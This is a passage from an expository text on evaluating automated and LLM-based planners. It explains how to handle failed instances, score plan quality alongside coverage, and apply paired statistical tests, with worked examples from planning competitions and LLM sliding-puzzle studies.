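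Goebel and Zips warn that a plan that is too short may leave out necessary actions, and they explain that GPT-o1's average is low partly because the model sometimes concluded that no solution existed and returned no plan. But they also describe models as overestimating or underestimating plan lengths based on how their averages compare with Fast Downward's, and the averages aren't enough to show this. Gemini 2 Flash Thinking solved only 35% of the problems, yet its average of 39.08 actions was one of the closest to Fast Downward's because its overlong plans and its incomplete ones balanced out.

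Fast Downward is also the wrong baseline here, because Goebel and Zips ran it in its LAMA configuration, which doesn't guarantee optimal plans. In Blocks, GPT-o3 mini solved all 20 problems with an average of 18.5 actions. The average optimum is therefore at most 18.5, so Fast Downward's plans were at least 45% longer than necessary in total. GPT-o3 mini's average gap relative to Fast Downward would be −8.4 actions, even if some of its plans were too long.

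## Keeping failed instances in the comparison

A failed attempt has no gap, and Cheng and Ling point out that recording it as zero would reward the failure. Comparing planners' gaps therefore seems to require using only the commonly solved instances, those on which every planner returned a valid plan.

### What the commonly solved instances can show

The instances that both planners solve are a good test of which one returns the shorter plan when both succeed. Both planners face the same tasks, and the evaluator doesn't need C*, because the difference between the gaps, (L_A − C*) − (L_B − C*), is just L_A − L_B. This comparison is useful to a warehouse where both planners can solve all the daily tasks, and to a researcher who wants to know whether a new training method shortens plans on the instances that the old one already solved.

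*Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) compares seven hierarchical planners this way. These systems break a large task into smaller ones by following recipes in the input. On the problems that all seven solved, every system had the same median plan length in five of seven domains, including 146 actions in Blocksworld and 57 in Depots. The medians differed only in Barman, where they ranged from 38 to 44, and in Rover, where they ranged from 90 to 146. These medians leave out every problem on which even one system failed. Systems with equal medians can also differ in plan length, since plans of 10, 20 and 30 actions have the same median as plans of 10, 20 and 60.

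Restricting the comparison to solved instances does little harm if it removes very few of them. For example, *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* plots plan lengths only for problems that every training run solved, but its planner, Moose, solved nearly all the problems.

### How the common set misleads

Suppose a test set has 100 instances. Planner A solves only the 60 easiest, all optimally. Planner B solves all 100, but each of its plans costs 10% more than the optimum. On the 60 instances that both solve, A's cost ratio is 1 and B's is 1.1, so A does better on every instance. This comparison leaves out the 40 instances that only B solved. If each valid plan scores C*/L, the optimal cost divided by the plan's cost, and each failure scores 0, A averages 0.60 over the 100 instances and B averages 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

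Leaving out failed instances can favour a planner that solves few problems, as it did in an analysis of the 2011 planning competition. Linares López and colleagues tested plan quality only on "double hits", the problems that both planners in a pair had solved. LAMA-2011, the winner of the satisficing track, solved 250 of the 280 problems, and CPT4 solved 52. The two planners therefore had at most 52 solved problems in common, less than a fifth of the track, and on these the test favoured CPT4 at the 99.9% confidence level. Under the official score, which gives zero for a failure, LAMA-2011 had 216 points and CPT4 had 48.

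When plan lengths are averaged only over instances that every planner solved, adding a planner can also reverse the order of two others. Suppose 50 instances are easy and 50 are hard. A's plans have 10 actions on the easy instances and 60 on the hard ones, while B's have 12 and 44. Both planners solve everything, so B's plans are shorter on average, at 28 actions to A's 35. If a third planner, C, solves only the easy half, adding it removes the hard instances from the comparison, and A's average of 10 is now shorter than B's 12.

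| | Easy instances | Hard instances | Mean before C joins | Mean after C joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 10 | 60 | 35 | 10 |
| Planner B | 12 | 44 | 28 | 12 |

The ranking changes even though A and B produce the same plans as before. C fails on the hard half of the instances, so the common set no longer includes those on which B was better. In Seipp's example, discussed earlier, the new planner instead changed the ranking by finding a better plan.

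The set of tasks solved by every planner shrinks quickly as the number of planners grows. Only 29 of the 280 tasks in the 2011 optimal track were solved by all 12 planners. Twenty-four of those 29 came from three domains (NoMystery, VisitAll and ParcPrinter), and eight of the 14 domains had none. The track's winner, FDSS-1, and Gamer had 136 solved tasks in common.

Comparing each pair of planners only on the problems both solve keeps other planners from affecting the result, but it can produce rankings that go in a circle. Suppose A and B both solve group X, where A's plans are shorter. B and C both solve group Y, where B's are shorter, and A and C both solve group Z, where C's are shorter. Each planner fails on the remaining group. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Linares López and colleagues warn that their quality comparisons can't rule out such cycles, because each pair of planners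 has its own set of problems.

An optimal solver can distort the comparison the most if the evaluator treats it as one more planner, because its time-outs then remove the hardest instances for every planner. Suppose there are 20 instances at each optimal length from 10 to 50 in steps of 10, and the solver finishes only those of length 30 or less. Learned planner A has a gap of 0 at lengths 10 and 20, 2 at 30, 10 at 40 and 20 at 50. Learned planner B always has a gap of 4. On the 60 instances that the solver finished, A's mean gap is 0.7 and B's is 4. On all 100 instances, A's mean gap is 6.4 and B's is still 4.

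The evaluator can compare A and B without the solver. A's plans average 36.4 actions over the 100 instances and B's average 34, so B's are shorter on average, even though C* is unknown for the last 40. The solver's time limit should determine which gaps the evaluator can calculate, but never which instances the evaluator uses to compare two learned planners.

### Scores that count a failure as zero

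The ratio score in the International Planning Competition's satisficing tracks keeps every instance, because a valid plan earns C*/L and a failure earns 0. Dividing a planner's total score by the number of instances N gives the success-weighted efficiency:

SWE = (1/N) · Σ Sᵢ · C*ᵢ / Lᵢ,

where Sᵢ is 1 if the planner returned a valid plan for instance i and 0 if it failed.

Let n be the number of instances solved. The sum has n terms that aren't zero, so it equals n times the average of C*/L over the valid plans. Dividing by N gives

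SWE = (n/N) · (average of C*/L over the valid plans),

which is coverage multiplied by quality. A valid plan earns at most 1, so the score can't exceed coverage. Every optimal plan earns exactly 1, so the score can't fall below the optimality rate. Planner A's 0.60 in the 100-instance example is 0.60 × 1, and planner B's 0.91 is 1 × 0.91.

Research on robot navigation uses the same formula, called *success weighted by path length*, with the distance the robot travelled in place of L and the shortest possible distance in place of C*. *Success weighted by cost* replaces distance with cost. Lehnert and colleagues report it for Searchformer with one change, dividing C* by the larger of L and C* so that no plan can score above 1. This makes no difference if C* is correct. If a recorded optimum is too high, however, a plan that beats it scores exactly 1, which hides the error. An evaluator should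 check for such plans before applying the cap.

Lehnert and colleagues' results show how closely success weighted by cost can follow coverage. With the best of 64 samples, the final Searchformer model solved 95.5% of the Sokoban puzzles, found optimal plans for 93.7% of all the puzzles, and scored 0.953. Almost all of its valid plans were optimal or close to it, so the quality factor was nearly 1 and the score adds little to the solve rate. A much larger model that they trained without search records solved 96.5% of the puzzles but only 92.2% optimally, and scored 0.958. Its higher score and lower optimality rate are both within the reported errors of Searchformer's.

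### Separating illegal, incomplete and overlong plans

Cheng and Ling split the same score into three factors to find out where planning fails. They tested three OpenAI models (Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna) and four Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5) on the sliding puzzles described earlier, using 320 main boards and 80 harder ones with longer optimal solutions. Each model had to return its whole solution in one response, without tools or feedback. Each model attempted every board three times, producing 1,200 outputs per model and 8,400 in total.

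Replaying the moves shows whether each output is illegal, legal but short of the goal, or complete. Cheng and Ling define three quantities:

- R, execution reliability, is the share of outputs in which every move is legal.
- Q, planning coordination, is the share of legal outputs that end at the goal.
- E, action economy, is the average of C*/L over the complete outputs.

Success-weighted efficiency is the product of R (the share of outputs that are legal), Q (the share of legal outputs that reach the goal) and economy. On the main boards, Luna produced 960 outputs, of which 46 were illegal, 338 were legal but missed the goal, and 576 were complete. So R is 914/960, Q is 576/914, and their product is the coverage, 576/960 or 60%. Multiplying by Luna's economy of 0.629 gives 0.377. The identity is arithmetic, so it holds even if the three kinds of failure depend on one another.

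| Model | Legal (R) | Legal plans reaching the goal (Q) | Economy (E) | Mean gap, in moves | Optimal, of all outputs | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 100% | 0.830 | 8.3 | 26.7% | 0.830 |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 0.807 | 9.7 | 24.0% | 0.807 |
| Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.745 | 13.0 | 10.1% | 0.745 |
| Sol 5.6 | 98.3% | 85.0% | 0.558 | 28.4 | 0% | 0.466 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 98.2% | 85.7% | 0.541 | 30.5 | 0% | 0.456 |
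| Luna 5.6 | 95.2% | 63.0% | 0.629 | 19.1 | 0% | 0.377 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 96.6% | 58.0% | 0.615 | 19.8 | 0.8% | 0.344 |

Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 solved every board on every attempt, so their coverage is identical. But most of their plans are not optimal, and the plans get worse as the boards get harder. Between boards with an optimal length of 30 and those with an optimal length of 40, Astra's economy fell from 0.82 to 0.63 and Opus 5.5's from 0.73 to 0.54. Because none of these models failed, their gaps are averages over the same 960 attempts and can be compared directly.

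The gaps of the other four models are averages over different sets of boards. Luna and Haiku have smaller gaps and better economy than Sol and Sonnet, so they would rank higher in a table of valid plans alone. But they completed only 60% and 56% of their attempts, compared with about 84% for Sol and Sonnet, and Luna and Haiku rank last on the joint score. Haiku ranks fourth of the seven models on optimality rate, even though it completed the fewest boards, because it returned about eight optimal plans while Sol, Sonnet and Luna returned none.

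Part of Luna's and Haiku's advantage in economy comes from which boards they completed. The average optimal length is 25 over all the main boards, but 21.9 over Luna's successes and 21.4 over Haiku's, and plans tend to be closer to optimal on boards with shorter optimal plans. Cheng and Ling note that this difference in boards can't explain the whole advantage, because Luna and Haiku also have better economy than Sol and Sonnet at each optimal length.

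Boards of equal length can still differ in difficulty. At length 40, 41.7% of Luna's legal plans and 31.9% of Haiku's reached the goal, compared with 76.6% of Sol's. If Luna and Haiku succeeded mainly on the easier 40-move boards, Sol's average also includes long, indirect solutions to boards that Luna and Haiku failed. Comparing two models only on the boards both completed would test this. Cheng and Ling kept every complete move list, so the calculation needs no new model runs.

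On the harder boards, a mean gap calculated only from successes can rest on very few outputs. Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 again completed every attempt, with mean gaps of 71, 80 and 99 moves. Sol completed 64% of its attempts with a mean gap of 182. Luna completed 10%, or 24 of 240, with a mean gap of 130. The joint scores were 0.152 for Sol and 0.029 for Luna. These boards all have two or three blocked cells, whereas the main set also includes boards with none or one, so length alone doesn't explain the drop from the main set.

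The three factors are useful for diagnosis, but none should be used alone. A model that always returned a single legal move would have a perfect R and a Q of zero. R also counts whole plans, so a model that makes one mistake per thousand moves will look less reliable if its plans are longer.

### What a single score hides

In the 2011 satisficing track, two very different planners had nearly the same score. Probe solved 233 problems and scored 177.1 points, while FD-Autotune-2 solved 193 and scored 178.2. Dividing points by problems solved gives an average plan quality of 0.76 for Probe and 0.92 for FD-Autotune-2, measured against the best plans that any competitor found. Someone who needs to solve as many problems as possible should choose Probe, and someone who can fall back on another planner may prefer FD-Autotune-2, but their total scores are too close to guide this choice.

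Organisers of the first planning competition, in 1998, ran into this problem. Long and Fox (2003) recall in *The 3rd International Planning Competition* that the organisers tried to combine planning time, plan length and performance relative to the other entrants in one formula. The formula produced counter-intuitive results with only five planners, and the organisers replaced it with two separate measures, plan length and time.

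Like the cost ratio, the score penalises an extra action more heavily on short instances, so a planner with costlier plans can score higher. Linares López and colleagues give an example with four tasks whose optimal costs are 1, 2, 6 and 8. One planner's plans cost 1, 2, 10 and 11, and the other's cost 2, 4, 6 and 8. The first planner scores about 3.3 and the second scores 3, although the second's average plan cost is lower (5 against 6). The second planner loses half a point for two extra actions on the task with an optimum of 2, while the first loses only 0.4 for four extra actions on the task with an optimum of 6. Success-weighted efficiency has the same property.

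Zero is one possible score for a failure, and the right score depends on what happens next. Suppose the 100 instances in the first example come from Blocksworld, and a user runs the hand-written rule whenever VAL rejects A's plan. If the rule's plans are 22% longer than optimal, about the average that Slaney and Thiébaux found on random instances, A and the rule together score 0.60 + 0.40/1.22, or 0.93, slightly better than B's 0.91. A failure may also be worse than no plan. If a robot carries out an unchecked plan and drops its load halfway, the evaluator might score a failure as −1, and A's average would be 0.20.

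Studies of planning speed also have to account for unsolved problems, and they have done so in different ways. According to Linares López and colleagues, the analysis of the 2002 competition counted an unsolved problem as taking infinite time, and the organisers of the fifth competition counted it as taking twice the time limit. Linares López and colleagues used the time limit itself, 1,800 seconds. This assumes that every planner that failed would have solved the problem at exactly that point, and so reduces the influence of coverage.

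Partial credit is another option, but it can favour short plans that fail. Goebel and Zips report "execution fidelity", the share of a plan's actions that a model executes validly. Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced short, often incomplete plans and executed about two thirds of its actions validly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking solved more of the problems (63%) but had lower fidelity, which Goebel and Zips attribute to its longer plans. A plan that stops early has fewer chances to break a rule, so execution fidelity should be reported with coverage.

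### From coverage to paired tests

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by reporting coverage before any gap, for each domain and each band of optimal length. Next comes a two-by-two table for each pair of planners that matter to the study's claims. Linares López and colleagues' figures for FDSS-1 and Gamer, from the 2011 optimal track, give this table:

| | Gamer solved | Gamer failed |
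|---|---|---|
| FDSS-1 solved | 136 | 49 |
| FDSS-1 failed | 12 | 83 |

The top left cell gives the size of the pair's common set, 136 of 280 tasks. The other diagonal shows how much the planners complement each other. With enough time to run both, they would solve 197 tasks, 12 more than FDSS-1 alone.

McNemar's test compares the two planners task by task, as the earlier comparison of optimality rates did. It uses only the 61 tasks that one planner solved and the other didn't. If the planners were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 49 to 12 would happen less than once in 100,000 trials.

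Differences in coverage can be misleading without this table. FDSS-1 solved every task that FDSS-2 solved and three more, a split of 3 to 0. ForkInit solved ten more tasks than Gamer, with 39 tasks that only ForkInit solved and 29 that only Gamer solved. Equally good planners would produce a split at least as uneven as either of these more than 20% of the time, so neither difference is convincing.

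Hill, Wissow and Ruml (2024), in *Comparing Planners*, criticise McNemar's test because it depends on failures and ignores the size of a difference. If one planner solves three problems in 1, 2 and 3 seconds and another takes 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, the test finds no difference. It also misses differences in plan length. Astra and Opus 5.5 completed every sliding puzzle, so McNemar's test on completed boards finds no difference between them, even though Opus 5.5's plans were longer.

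For this reason, the evaluator also needs to compare lengths on each pair's common set, in bands of optimal length. In the example with 50 easy and 50 hard instances, A's plans are two actions shorter on the easy half and 16 longer on the hard half. Adding C to the study adds separate comparisons with A and with B, and leaves the comparison between A and B unchanged. For each band, the evaluator should also report how many instances the common set contains and how many it leaves out.

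The Wilcoxon signed-rank test can check whether a difference in plan length is consistent. On each common instance, the evaluator subtracts the length of B's plan from the length of A's, drops the ties and ranks the remaining differences by size, ignoring the sign. The evaluator then adds up the ranks separately for the instances where A's plan was shorter and those where B's was. If the planners are equally good, the two sums should be similar. Long and Fox, in *The international planning competition series and empirical evaluation of AI planning systems*, recommend the test because it doesn't assume that the differences follow a particular distribution. Differences between planners usually grow with the size of the problem, so they rarely follow the bell curve that a paired t-test assumes.

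The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is easy to confuse with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks both planners' results together and ignores which results belong to the same instance. Planner evaluations have paired data, so they should use the signed-rank test.

Using ranks also discards the size of the differences, beyond their order. Suppose A's plans are two actions shorter than B's on 11 instances and 200 actions longer on the twelfth. The signed-rank test favours A, with a p-value of about 0.03, although A uses 178 more actions in total. The largest difference gets rank 12 whether it is 4 actions or 200. The mean gap and the worst gap therefore belong next to the p-value.

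The evaluator also has to decide whether to include failures in the signed-rank test. Long and Fox rank unsolved problems last when they compare speed. If plan length is treated the same way in the first 100-instance example, A's 60 wins take ranks 1 to 60, which add up to 1,830, and its 40 failures take the highest ranks, which add up to 3,220 for B. The test then favours B with a p-value of about 0.02. On the common set alone, A's plan is shorter on all 60 instances and the same test overwhelmingly favours A. Linares López and colleagues found in 2011 that treating failures as infinitely bad plans ranked the planners almost exactly by coverage, so they used only instances that both planners solved.

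*Results of Analysis*, part of Long and Fox's report on the 2002 competition, compares pairs of planners both on the problems that at least one of them solved and on the problems that both solved. For planners with hand-written control rules, the two comparisons barely differed because these planners solved almost everything. When the two comparisons disagree, it means that one planner succeeds more often and the other returns shorter plans.

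The joint score comes after these comparisons, along with the value the evaluator assigned to a failure. If C* is known only to lie between 38 and 42, a plan of length 46 earns between 0.83 and 0.91, so the joint score is also a range. The bootstrap can estimate the joint score's uncertainty, and Cheng and Ling used it with 5,000 resamples of whole boards. McNemar's test needs a single outcome per instance, so a study with several attempts per instance should either fix in advance which attempt counts or apply the signed-rank test to the per-instance success rates.

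Testing many pairs produces some small p-values by chance. Seven models form 21 pairs, so a study-wide threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.0024 per pair. Long and Fox used 0.001 per pair for the 2002 competition.

None of these tests measures whether one planner falls further behind as the instances grow. Hill and colleagues propose a method for running times that fits an exponential curve to each planner's times, then repeatedly simulates new data from the fit to see how often one planner's curve grows more slowly. In Gripper, all three planner configurations they tested solved every task, so coverage couldn't separate them, but the method gave an 89% probability that one configuration scaled better than another. An evaluator could treat plan quality similarly by fitting a line to each planner's cost ratio against C* and resampling the instances. Failures still need a separate curve of coverage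 against C*, because the cost-ratio line ends at the last instance the planner solved.
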